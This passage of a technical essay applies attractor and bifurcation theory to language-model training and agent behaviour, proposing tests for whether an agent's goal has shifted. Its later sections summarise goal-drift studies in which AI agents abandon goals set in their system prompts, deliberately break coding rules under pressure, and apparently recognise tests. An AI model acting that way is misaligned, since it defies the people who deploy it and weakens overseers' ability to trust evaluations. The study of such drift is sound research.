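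The contraction rate is the most direct evidence on whether a bifurcation occurred, because Song and colleagues distinguish their phases by its sign. The rate could pass smoothly through zero in a bifurcation, since an attractor can gain stability gradually. But the rate before the jump is about zero instead of clearly negative, and every estimate except the one at step 0 pools several checkpoints, so the data do not show at which step stability changed.

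The contraction is also weak in the eight finished models, at an estimated 0.011 per layer. Over their 28 to 48 layers, that would shrink a deviation by only 27 to 41%, so the states barely settle by the last layer.

The results support the view that Pythia's internal representations reorganized rapidly early in training, but they leave open whether an attractor of the layer-by-layer system appeared or became stable. They do not show a bifurcation of the training process, because Song and colleagues did not vary its settings. The study also covered only one training run and did not test the model's answers. An experiment is still needed that repeats steps 256 to 512 with several seeds, saves a checkpoint every few steps, and estimates the contraction rate separately at each one. A second set of runs at half the learning rate would show whether the change takes about twice as many steps, as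 it should if the weights are following the same smooth path more slowly.

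## Tests that separate the explanations

Ecologists faced this problem long before language models existed. When a clear lake suddenly turns murky, or algae overgrow a coral reef, managers need to know whether removing the cause will bring the old ecosystem back. In *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) reviewed the patterns that field researchers treat as signs of several attractors: a jump over time, two clusters among sites, or two separate curves relating the state of the sites to some condition. They concluded that these patterns never prove that several attractors exist, because a sudden change in the environment or a steep response without a bifurcation can also produce them. Experiments provide stronger evidence.

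### Four tests from ecology

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 experiments that used one of four tests for two attractors:

| Test | What the experimenter does | Two attractors found | Only one found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Slowly raises a control parameter, then lowers it, to see if the system switches at different values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
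| Non-recovery | Disturbs the system once, to see if it stays away from its old state | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | Starts from different states under the same conditions, to see if they stay different | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | Treats several copies identically, to see if they end in different states | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In total, 13 experiments found two attractors, 8 found only one, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Schröder and colleagues accepted a state as stable only if it lasted until all the original organisms had been replaced by new ones. Otherwise, long-lived survivors could preserve a pattern that nothing else sustains. Scheffer and Carpenter give the example of Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, which stayed clear for six years after an intervention in its food web, then began to turn murky again.

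The discontinuity test, which looks for hysteresis, takes a lot of time, and the only conclusive example in the review used baker's yeast. Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015) later exposed cyanobacteria to stressful levels of light and found hysteresis between two stable states, as described in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*. The population recovered late when conditions improved. But a sweep can also change the system it tests. The cyanobacteria adapted to strong light during the experiment, which took them off the predicted path and saved them from extinction.

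Researchers found two attractors in 10 of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments but only 3 of the 9 conclusive field experiments. Constant laboratory conditions may make a second attractor easier to detect, or an artificial setup may create one that doesn't exist in nature. AI experiments resemble laboratory work because researchers can copy a state exactly and repeat a run thousands of times. A second attractor found in a closed text loop may likewise be absent from conversations with real users, whose messages keep changing the conditions.

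Field evidence is weaker still. *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems* (Capon, Lynch and colleagues, 2015) examined 135 papers whose titles suggested abrupt change. It shortlisted 50, of which 27 met its basic criteria for showing that a pressure had changed an ecosystem. Nineteen of the 27 claimed a nonlinear change, but only five of these followed the ecosystem after the pressure had ended. Many of the rejected papers compared different sites at one moment, much as researchers compare AI models of different sizes, instead of following one site over time.

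### The same tests on an AI system

To test for a discontinuity in a conversation or feedback loop, a researcher raises a setting such as steering strength in small steps without restarting the loop. The researcher waits at each step until the behavior stops changing, then lowers the setting in the same way. In training, the setting could be the share of harmful examples in the data, with each stage starting from the previous stage's weights.

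The state has to carry over between steps of the sweep. Schröder and colleagues write that varying the parameter in separate experimental units cannot reveal a discontinuity. Dubiński and colleagues trained a separate model for each data mixture, and Bigelow and colleagues wrote a new context for each measurement, so those experiments do not qualify. The sweep also has to go some way past each switching value, because the state moves very slowly at a fold. But an incomplete loop is enough to show a discontinuity if the setting returns well below the value where the system first switched and the system, given enough time, does not switch back.

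A non-recovery test keeps the settings fixed and disturbs the state once. In a conversation, the researcher could insert a passage, let the model write several replies, then delete the passage and continue from the replies. In training, the researcher could switch briefly to different data, then return to the original data.

To test for divergence, a researcher could start some conversations with friendly exchanges and others with hostile ones, delete these openings after a few replies, and see whether the conversations become alike. The corresponding training experiment trains one harmful and one harmless model on the same intermediate data.

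Testing for random divergence requires changing only the seed between runs, as Kaplanski did with undisturbed pairs of text loops and Zhao and colleagues did with repeated training runs. This test gives little information about the mechanism, and the outcomes count as separate attractors only if they last.

In a text loop with a limited context, a new pattern should last well beyond the time the loop takes to replace all the text from before the test, which is the counterpart of replacing every organism. Kaplanski's main loop did this in 10 to 15 steps. A loop that keeps its full history never replaces any text, so the researcher has to delete the disturbance.

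Training has no such convenient limit. Many training algorithms use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone takes a million steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e, and fine-tuning runs are usually far shorter. So researchers must show that the scores have leveled off, and then continue training for several times as long.

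### Four controls

These tests can establish that a system has two attractors, but they do not explain a particular jump. Four additional experiments address that.

#### Freeze the settings and restart

One test is to restore a state saved before the jump, hold every setting at its value just after the jump, and run the system with many seeds. If the old behavior persists, its attractor probably still exists, which would mean a fold bifurcation did not cause the jump. If the system abandons the old behavior in every run, a fold is possible.

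Restoring a training state requires the weights and also the running averages of past gradients that common algorithms keep, because those averages affect the next step. If the tipping was rate-induced, the attractor may have moved so far that the saved state now lies outside its basin. The researcher then has to restart from a state that reached the current settings slowly.

#### Change only the speed

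The earlier design for Pollanen's coefficient β compares slow and fast sweeps with equal total exposure to each value. The researcher then holds the settings constant until both runs stop changing.

#### Change only the noise

Temperature is a poor way to control noise in a language model because it changes the next-token distribution itself, which can move or destroy attractors.

Jones's feedback loop allows a cleaner comparison, because feeding back the average of 64 randomly drawn tokens instead of 8 reduces the noise without changing the expected vector. Similarly, larger batches in training make each gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

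In ordinary text generation, a researcher can keep the settings fixed and record when each of many runs switches. If settled runs have the same small chance of switching at every step, no matter how long they have lasted, noise is the likely cause.

#### Rescore the same outputs

One test replaces the pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure, such as the log odds of a correct answer. It is usually the easiest control to run and should come first. GPT-3's apparent jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens.

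### Predicted results

The table gives the result each explanation predicts, assuming weak noise and a second attractor for the first three. "Before" and "after" refer to parameter values below and above the one where the jump occurred.

| Test | Fold | Basin crossing caused by noise | Rate-induced tipping | Steep crossover | Metric artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sweep up and down | Switches at two different values | Switching values vary between runs | No switch | Same curve both ways | Same curve both ways |
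| One large push | Lasting change before; old state gone after | Lasting change | Lasting change | Recovery | Recovery |
| Different starts | Two outcomes before, one after | Two outcomes before and after | Two outcomes before and after | One outcome | One outcome |
| Different seeds | Same outcome, except near the fold | Different outcomes | Same outcome, except near the critical speed | No lasting difference | No lasting difference |
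| Restart from the old state | Leaves again | Stays for a long time | Stays, if placed on the moved attractor | Moves to the new behavior | Moves to the current value |
| Change only the speed | Switches at every speed | Slower sweeps switch at lower values | No switch below a critical speed | Any lag shrinks in slower sweeps | Any lag shrinks in slower sweeps |
| Less noise | Still switches | Switches become much rarer | Still switches | Still steep | Score still jumps |
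| Continuous score | Still jumps | Still jumps | Still jumps | Steep but continuous | Gradual |

No single test separates all five explanations. Restarting from the old state distinguishes a fold from a basin crossing but not from a steep crossover, because the old behavior is no longer a settled state after either a fold or a steep crossover. The sweep in both directions separates a fold from a steep crossover. A steep crossover and a metric artifact differ only in the last row, and only in degree.

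A basin crossing caused by one large push gives different results in two rows. Reducing the noise does not make the crossing rarer, and repeating the same push with different seeds usually gives the same outcome, unless the push ends close to the basin boundary.

Separately trained models of different sizes share no state, so most of the table does not apply to them. Researchers can still rescore the models' answers and train each size several times.

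### The tests applied to the example equation

For example, in a very slow, noise-free sweep of dx/dt = λ + x − x³, the state switches at λ = 0.385 as λ increases and at λ = −0.385 as it decreases, a gap of 0.77.

A system with one attractor can appear to do the same. In dx/dt = (λ − x)/400, x always approaches λ, but it takes 400 time units for the distance to shrink by a factor of e. If λ rises by 0.001 per time unit, x trails it by 0.4, and it trails by the same amount on the way back. It therefore passes zero at λ = 0.4 on the way up and −0.4 on the way down. Slower sweeps reveal the difference:

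| Change in λ per time unit | Gap in the example equation | Gap in the slow system with one attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Limit of very slow change | 0.77 | 0 |

Noise complicates this comparison because a slower sweep gives it more time to push the state across the boundary. At σ = 0.1, the gap between typical switching values is about 0.65 when λ changes by 0.0001 per time unit and about 0.60 when λ changes ten times more slowly. The gap would eventually close as the sweep slowed further, but much more gradually than in the system that only lags.

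With λ fixed at 0.3, the other ecological tests also show two attractors. A state starting at −1 settles at −0.79, and one starting at +1 settles at 1.13. A state at −0.79 returns there after a push of +0.4 but not after a push of +0.5. At λ = 0.395, just past the fold, every starting state settles at 1.16.

Suppose x has jumped up and a researcher wants to know why. If λ is 0.3 and σ is 0.1, a state placed back at −0.79 stays for about 1,300 time units on average. Halving σ raises this average to about 5 billion, so the attractor still exists and noise caused the jump. If λ is 0.395, a state placed at −1 leaves after about 23 time units even without noise, because only the ghost of the attractor remains. A researcher who watched for only 10 time units could not tell these cases apart.

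Rescoring also distinguishes the two systems in the table, as expected. A score that records only whether x is above zero jumps in both systems, but x itself jumps in the example equation and rises steadily in the slow system.

### What a positive or negative result leaves open

A system can pass all four ecological tests even if a fold didn't cause the jump. A system with two attractors may have a fold at some parameter value, but it can also cross between basins at any value where both attractors exist. The restart test is therefore essential, because it uses the settings at which the jump happened.

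Apparent hysteresis is weak evidence unless the researcher varies the speed of the sweep. Scheffer and Carpenter point out that some hysteresis-like pattern always appears unless the system responds much faster than the conditions change. Faassen and colleagues warn that a slow response can obscure a system's true state. This is a particular problem for fine-tuning, where the weights may still be changing when the run ends.

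The absence of hysteresis does not rule out a bifurcation either. The transcritical bifurcation described earlier has none, and many period doublings reverse at the same parameter value where they began. To detect such a bifurcation, researchers have to check whether the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances near the suspected value.

Chaotic runs from almost identical starts also separate, even without two attractors. Schröder and colleagues expect chaotic runs to differ irregularly and runs with two attractors to fall repeatedly into the same two patterns. Jones found chaos at many settings of the feedback loop, so a difference between a few AI runs is not enough to show that there are two attractors.

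Negative results can also be misleading. Schröder and colleagues note that the push and divergence tests work only within the parameter range where both attractors exist. Even in that range, the tests may miss the second attractor because the push is too small or all the starting states lie in one basin. In a system with billions of weights, a researcher can try only a tiny share of the possible starting states and push directions.

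According to Scheffer and Carpenter, the only way to rule out several attractors is to show that every starting state leads to the same outcome, which is very difficult in practice. They question whether the burden of proof should always fall on those who claim several attractors exist. Wrongly assuming only one attractor could lead people to believe pollution is easy to reverse. A developer who assumes that retraining will always restore a model's old behavior takes a similar risk.

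### Hysteresis in regularized networks

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, report hysteresis in small neural networks, but they ran a divergence test rather than a sweep in both directions. They studied *L2 regularization*, which adds β times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. If β is high enough, training drives all the weights close to zero, which leaves a useless network they call the trivial model.

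In the simplest experiment, the networks predicted one number from two others that were closely correlated with it. As β increased, the error rose smoothly in networks with one hidden layer until they became trivial, but jumped in networks with two. The abstract and the opening of the introduction mistakenly reverse these results, but the later sections and the figures attribute the jump to the deeper networks.

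Ersoy and Wiesner used two procedures, neither of which decreased β. In the first, each network started from the weights of the one trained at the previous, slightly lower β, and in the second, each started from random weights. The networks with inherited weights kept the useful solution up to a higher β. Near the critical value, some randomly started networks found the useful solution, while others became trivial. Ersoy and Wiesner state in one sentence of the appendix that random starts delay the transition, but they describe the opposite in the rest of the passage.

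Two outcomes at the same β suggest that training has two attractors. But each randomly started network trained for only a fixed number of passes through the data, while the inherited weights had also benefited from all the earlier training stages. Some of the networks that failed may therefore have needed more time. The evidence would be stronger if the randomly started networks had trained until they stopped changing.

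#### What a downward sweep might show

A caricature with one number for each layer of weights suggests what would happen if β decreased again. A network with two hidden layers has three layers of weights, so let the loss be

(1 − abc)²/2 + β(a² + b² + c²)

If all three weights start at the same value w, they remain equal, and with small steps gradient descent follows

dw/dt = w²(1 − w³) − 2βw

Near w = 0, the last term dominates, so small weights shrink toward zero and the trivial solution is an attractor for every β above 0. The useful solution satisfies w(1 − w³) = 2β. It starts at w = 1 when β = 0, falls to 0.79 at β = 0.2, and vanishes in a fold at β = 0.236, where w is 0.63.

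A network that inherits its weights keeps the useful solution until the fold. A network that starts at w = 0.3 reaches that solution only if β is below 0.146, and one that starts at 0.5 only if β is below 0.219. Between these two values of β, the outcome depends on the starting weight, as it did in the experiment. Once the weights have reached zero, lowering β does not restore the useful solution, which would take a new start or a large enough push to the weights.

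With one hidden layer, the corresponding loss is (1 − ab)²/2 + β(a² + b²), and two equal weights settle at √(1 − 2β). They shrink continuously to zero as β rises to 0.5 and grow again along the same curve when β falls. The solution a = b = 0 changes from repelling to attracting as β rises past 0.5, so this is a real bifurcation, but it has no hysteresis.

Ersoy and Wiesner call the jump in deeper networks a first-order phase transition. Physicists usually place such a transition where two states are equally favorable. In the three-weight example, the useful and trivial solutions have equal loss at β = 0.198, but both are attractors there. Gradient descent doesn't depend on which solution has the lower loss, so a network in the useful solution stays there until the fold at β = 0.236. So a phase transition in this sense need not be a bifurcation of the training process.

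### Early-warning signals

All the tests so far require an experiment, and most of them begin after a jump. Researchers have also looked for *early-warning signals*, which are changes in a system's ordinary fluctuations before it tips. The most common signals follow from the slow recovery near a fold. If weak random noise of strength σ acts on a state whose small deviations shrink by a factor of e in time τ, the variance of the state is about

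σ²τ/2

As the system approaches a fold, τ increases. The variance therefore rises, and successive measurements become more similar because each deviation lasts longer.

#### False alarms

Variance also rises when the noise gets stronger, even if the system is far from a fold. In the example equation at λ = 0, doubling σ quadruples the variance. Raising λ to about 0.354, close to the fold, while keeping σ constant also quadruples it.

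The correlation between successive measurements can distinguish a change in noise from an approaching fold. For measurements one time unit apart, it stays at 0.14 when only the noise changes but rises to 0.61 near the fold. This test works only if the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise at the next, because persistent noise can raise the correlation by itself.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, tested this kind of false alarm in six simulated systems. In some runs, a control parameter moved toward a tipping point, and the state began switching back and forth between two attractors (*flickering*). In others, the parameter stayed constant while the noise temporarily increased. In most systems, variance distinguished the two groups about as well as guessing. A neural network trained to recognize flickering did better in all six, but it missed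 flickering in two of five real records, both body temperatures of hibernating dormice.

Flickering is more specific than rising variance because it requires two states to switch between. But in a chatbot, a steep crossover can look similar. If each reply has a 50% chance of being hostile, independently of earlier replies, the model will switch between friendly and hostile replies, with streaks averaging two replies. Much longer streaks at fixed settings would suggest that each reply makes another of the same kind more likely, although feedback too weak to create a second attractor can also lengthen streaks.

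#### Missed transitions

A jump caused by noise may give no warning. If λ stays at 0.3 in the example equation, the recovery time and the variance around the lower attractor show no trend before the state escapes.

Abrupt climate shifts during the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events, may be a real example of basin crossing. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, analyzed a detailed ice-core record and concluded that it rules out a bifurcation. They argue that random fluctuations probably caused the shifts, which would make them very hard to predict. Other climate researchers have disagreed, and some think a response to changing external conditions fits the data better. The dispute shows how hard it is to identify a mechanism when the events can't be rerun.

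Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, note that the usual indicators also tend to fail when data are limited or the noise is correlated, and may miss rate-induced tipping. They trained a neural network to estimate how close a system is to tipping, using about a million simulated prediction tasks, all based on bifurcations. They report that it warned earlier and more accurately than the usual indicators across 14 other systems, and that it also worked for kinds of tipping absent from its training data. This is plausible for some rate-induced cases, since recovery can slow when an attractor moves too fast for the state to follow. Because recovery can also slow before a bifurcation, a successful warning does not identify the cause.

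#### Measuring warnings in AI systems

A single conversation is usually too short for these statistics. If deviations take τ turns to shrink by a factor of e, the relative error of a variance estimated over L turns is about √(2τ/L). For τ = 5 and L = 30, the error is about 58%, so even a doubling of the variance could easily be chance.

Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers can run 200 conversations from the same starting point and compare them at the same turn, which reduces the error to about 10%. They can also measure recovery directly by giving half of the conversations a small push and tracking how quickly the average difference between the groups disappears. This avoids mistaking stronger noise for slower recovery. Repeating the measurement at several fixed settings also lets them distinguish an approaching fold from a lag caused by rapid change.

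## What would show that a model's goal bifurcated

Sweeps, pushes and restarts can show that some behavior of a model lost its attractor, but that behavior could be a stylistic habit or an answer format. To show that the model's goal bifurcated, a researcher also has to show that the behavior was the pursuit of a goal, which requires a testable definition of a goal.

### A goal as something behavior returns to

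Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that moves toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the program still arrives at the same number. A building crew does something similar when it replaces a wall that someone removed overnight.

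A system's *effective goal* is the set of outcomes its behavior moves toward from varied starting points and returns toward after disturbances. It is an attractor described by its outcomes, and the system does not need to represent it internally.

This definition covers too much on its own. *Defining optimization* points out that most such definitions count every path into an attractor as optimization. By that standard, the "is it" cycle in Jones's feedback loop would be a goal. Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley with a ball that a robot is trying to move to the bottom. A barrier on the slope stops the first ball, but the robot can lift the second one over it. For an AI agent, the disturbances should therefore include obstacles that block its usual route, and the outcome should be something in its environment rather than in its own text.

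Other definitions start from a system's choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that best explains those choices. A utility function can change very little while behavior almost reverses. Suppose an investing agent gives weight w to low emissions and 1 − w to profit. A clean stock scores 10 for emissions and 4 for profit, and a dirty one scores 2 and 9, so the clean stock leads by 13w − 5. If the log odds of buying the clean stock are ten times this lead, the agent's behavior shows a steep crossover, from 88% of its money in the clean stock at w = 0.40 to 13% at w = 0.37.

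MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a given utility function predicts a system's choices. For a single decision with n options, their score is

max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)]

Here d is the option the system chooses, and π_β(d) is the probability that a model chooser would pick d. This probability is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of d), where β sets how consistently the model chooser favors better options. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it walks toward the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does.

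The score has no sign, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. If training gradually turned the first mouse into the second, the score would fall to zero and rise again, and measuring only before and after training would show no change. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a sign. The score also reflects only the situations tested. In a maze without obstacles, a mouse that repeats a memorized route scores the same as one that could find its way around a wall.

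We could tell these two mice apart by disturbing them. A bifurcation changes what a system returns to after a disturbance, so the effective goal is a better starting point than the score by MacDermott and colleagues, which can serve as an independent check.

### Five claims in one

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Suppose such an agent's system prompt (the standing instructions in its context) tells it to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. Its developer then fine-tunes the model on the decisions of profit-seeking managers, and the agent starts buying high-emission stocks.

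The state of this system is the portfolio and the transcript, which the model and the market simulation update at every step. The weights are parameters. The developer can vary them along one line by setting them to w₀ + sΔw, where w₀ is the original weights, Δw is the change from fine-tuning, and s scales that change. The claim that the agent's effective goal bifurcated at a critical value of s combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

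#### The goal is measurable apart from any single score

The obvious goal variable is the share of the portfolio in low-emission stocks. This share is more likely to measure a goal if it agrees with scores calculated from other behavior, such as what the agent buys with new money and what it does when its usual stocks are unavailable.

Such scores can give conflicting results. In one experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), several models put all their new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. A score based only on purchases would suggest that the goal was intact, while one based on holdings would suggest that it was gone.

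Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and some narrower goal always fits the same behavior. In the fund, "minimize emissions", "follow the system prompt" and "own wind farms" could all predict the same purchases.

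This is a good argument against claiming to have found the one true description of a goal. But an experiment can still distinguish between descriptions that someone has written down, for example by taking wind farms off the market. A claim about a bifurcation needs only one set of outcomes, fixed in advance, that the agent returns to at some values of s and not at others.

#### Behavior returned to the old target before the change

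Below the critical scale, the agent should rebuild a low-emission portfolio from many starting portfolios, after the experimenter has made bad trades on its behalf, and when the usual purchases are impossible.

But the system prompt stays in the context throughout, so the return may show only that the model keeps reading its instructions. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found evidence for this in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. They gave it a list of small programming tasks, some already completed, and located attention heads whose output encodes the next task. When they made 250 of these heads read a different task list, the model programmed the next task from that list in about 94% of cases. They conclude that the model often works out its current goal again from the prompt and the progress so far, instead of carrying it forward.

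An instruction in the prompt does not undermine the claim if the prompt stays the same at every value of s, because the prompt is then one of the fixed conditions. But the conclusion applies only to the agent's goal under that prompt. To test a goal that the model acquired in training, the researcher would have to leave the instruction out.

#### No start near the old target returns after the change

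The researcher holds s just past the critical value and starts the agent at and around its old target, using portfolios and transcripts from runs at lower s. If the attractor is gone, every run should eventually move away from the old target.

No finite number of runs can prove that the old attractor has disappeared, because a small basin may lie between the starting points tested. If the runs are short, a ghost (the slow region left where an attractor used to be) would look like a surviving attractor.

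Showing that a goal bifurcated also requires an open model or the developer's help, because only someone who controls the weights, the context and the tools can hold everything constant. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) studies how planted instructions persist in systems built on language models. Planted preferences stabilized over the period tested, while planted personas faded in two of three models. The paper does not claim a formal attractor, because outsiders cannot observe the full state of a deployed system or the rule that updates it.

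#### Neither speed nor noise explains the loss

If a goal is destroyed only when s changes quickly, it should survive when s rises slowly to the same value. Noise is harder to rule out as the cause, because random sampling will eventually make a model lose even a stable goal.

The spread of departure times can help distinguish noise-driven escape from a fold. Suppose runs placed at the old target stay for 40 steps on average. If noise gives each run the same chance of leaving at every step, about 22% leave within 10 steps and 8% are still there after 100. Past a fold, each run first has to pass through the ghost, so with weak noise the departures cluster around 40 steps. With strong noise the two patterns are hard to tell apart, and the researcher would have to rely on how the lifetime changes with s.

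#### The goal changed and nothing else did

An agent that starts buying an oil company's stock may now want profit, or it may now believe the company is clean. *World Model Science* (2026) proposes that agents on long tasks can stay in a correct or incorrect belief state for some time before they switch or recover. A false belief that sustains itself could even be bistable, in which case a real bifurcation could occur in the agent's beliefs without any change in its goal.

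The agent may also have lost an ability. If it only needs help keeping track of its work, it has not lost its goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a certain number of valid items and found that they often stopped too early. In some settings, standard agents completed no tasks, but software that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to 25–50%.

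Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Two models increasingly broke a rule in their system prompt even when nothing in the code argued against it. A judge model did not confirm that these violations were deliberate, so the models may have failed to follow the rule rather than chosen to break it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's abilities first, then compare its behavior with the best those abilities allow.

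A model's behavior could also change because it misread its instructions or recognized that it was being tested. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini pursued its assigned goal much more consistently when the prompt stated that its budget included the stocks it already held. In some transcripts, models also showed signs of recognizing the test, which could change their behavior during the test but not elsewhere.

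Some combination of beliefs can reconcile almost any action with almost any goal, so observation alone cannot show whether a model's goal or its beliefs changed. Interventions can narrow down the explanation, since correcting a belief should restore the old behavior only if that belief caused the change.

### An experiment with invented numbers

Suppose the developer tests the fund agent at several values of s. Each run lasts 200 steps, and the context holds the system prompt and the latest 20 steps. The developer waits until the agent settles, then moves 10, 20 or 50 percentage points of the portfolio from low-emission to high-emission stocks and records the trades in the transcript as the agent's own. The record drops out of the context after 20 steps, so it cannot sustain the new behavior by itself.

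A run counts as a return if its low-emission share stays within 5 points of the undisturbed level during the last 50 steps. At s = 0.65, where no low-emission level remains, any share above 70% counts. There are 200 runs for each combination, with different seeds and market conditions, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Scale s | Low-emission share without a push | Return after 10 points | Return after 20 points | Return after 50 points |
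|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 99% (96–100) | 98% (95–99) | 78% (72–83) |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% (95–99) | 81% (75–86) | 0% (0–2) |
| 0.575 | 79% | 65% (58–71) | 6% (3–10) | 0% (0–2) |
| 0.65 | 3% | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) |

These results follow the earlier example equation, rescaled so that its folds are at s = 0.1 and s = 0.6 and the low-emission share is 50 − 40x percent. The basin boundary varies by about 5 points between runs.

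The return rates are more informative than the jump from 79% to 3%. By testing more push sizes, the developer could estimate the push from which half of the runs return. That push is 54 points at s = 0.2, 24 at s = 0.5 and 12 at s = 0.575. These scales are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025 below the upper fold, so the push roughly halves each time the distance to the fold falls to a quarter, as expected near a fold.

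Lowering the upper limit on the return rate at s = 0.65 from 2% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a return. The developer would add undisturbed starts, portfolios with only low-emission stocks, and transcripts from the agent at s = 0.2. If these runs take about 40 steps to leave the old target at s = 0.65, they should take about 80 at s = 0.6125, which is a quarter as far past the fold.

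For the sweep, s rises from 0 to 0.7 by 0.02 every 200 steps and then falls back the same way. The transcript and portfolio carry over each time the weights change. In 40 sweeps, the low-emission share collapses at s = 0.59 on average and recovers at s = 0.11. If the switching values have a standard deviation of 0.03, each average is accurate to about ±0.01. The developer then repeats the sweeps with 400 steps at each value and gets averages of 0.58 and 0.12. The gap has narrowed only from 0.48 to 0.46, whereas a gap caused only by a slow response would have halved.

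Other explanations would leave different results:

| Explanation | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Noise | At s = 0.65, runs placed at the old target often stay for hundreds of steps and leave at scattered times |
| Too fast a change | The agent keeps its target if s rises slowly to 0.65 and loses it if s jumps there |
| Steep crossover | Runs recover from every push at every s, and slow sweeps trace the same curve in both directions |
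| Metric artifact | The low-emission share falls gradually, while the number of runs above a chosen cutoff drops suddenly |
| False belief | Correct emissions data restores the old portfolio at s = 0.65 |
| Lost ability | The agent also fails at other targets of equal difficulty, such as holding 80% technology stocks |
| Misread instruction | A clearer prompt restores the old portfolio |
| Recognition of a test | Return rates change when the same task looks more or less like a test |

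The result with a clearer prompt is ambiguous. A stronger instruction may correct a misunderstanding, but it may also move the fold to a higher s, just as steering shifts the point at which a persona takes over. The developer can check by clarifying the wording without adding emphasis, then repeating the sweep. If the prompt only moved the fold, the collapse should reappear at a higher s.

This experiment does not show that training went through a bifurcation. The critical scale also does not correspond to a particular training step, because the weights may not have moved in a straight line from w₀ to w₀ + Δw during fine-tuning.

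### What goal-drift experiments have measured

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, with 20 seeds per condition. They compared the agent's investments with those of a baseline agent that faced no conflicting pressure. In one setting, emails and news articles argued for the competing goal. In another, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its assigned goal of lower emissions, then recognize when to switch back.

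Every model drifted in some condition. When agents were under pressure and the prompt simply stated the goal, those told to maximize profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those told to minimize emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced drift. In the switching experiments, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

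Arike and colleagues also tested whether context length causes the drift by replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single long message that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so context length explains little of it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents imitate the patterns in their own transcripts. Such imitation might provide the feedback that could create a second attractor.

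These experiments make substantial progress toward a measurable goal variable. The score is based on agents' actions, and it broadly agreed with the goals they stated at the end. The experiments provide less evidence about whether agents return to their original goal, because the pressure usually continued to the end. The purchase score also covers the whole evaluation, so it would be above zero even for an agent that lapsed and fully recovered.

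#### Taking over a drifted portfolio

Menon and colleagues used a score that is based on the current portfolio and can fall back to zero. Newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly drifted in 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini run the fund until it drifted, and let each newer model take over for 10 steps. This is close to a return test, because the inherited portfolio and transcript are an unusual starting point for the new model.

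Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. In a second environment, where agents prioritized patients in a hospital's emergency queue, nearly all the models recovered from the same kind of takeover.

The failures to return do not establish a second attractor, because the pressure continued, the drifted transcript stayed in the context, and 10 steps may be too few. The successful returns are also uncertain. With 10 seeds, a model that returned every time could still have a true return rate of only 74%.

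One result in the same study looks like bistability. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. Over the next 10 steps, nearly every run followed either the old goal or the new one completely. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

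Menon and colleagues suggest that the models that did not switch may have overlooked the new prompt, which would be a failure of belief, or may have chosen to continue as before, which would be a matter of goals. A better test would give the same model the emissions prompt from the start in some runs and after a profit-seeking phase in others, then remove the old transcript and check whether the two groups still behave differently.

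#### Pressure in one direction and a pull back

Saebo and colleagues studied the same question in coding agents, which completed 12 tasks under a rule that favored one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the other value. When GPT-5 mini was told to favor efficiency over security, it deliberately broke the rule in none of the ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth task. When the rule and the comments were reversed, it hardly drifted from the rule.

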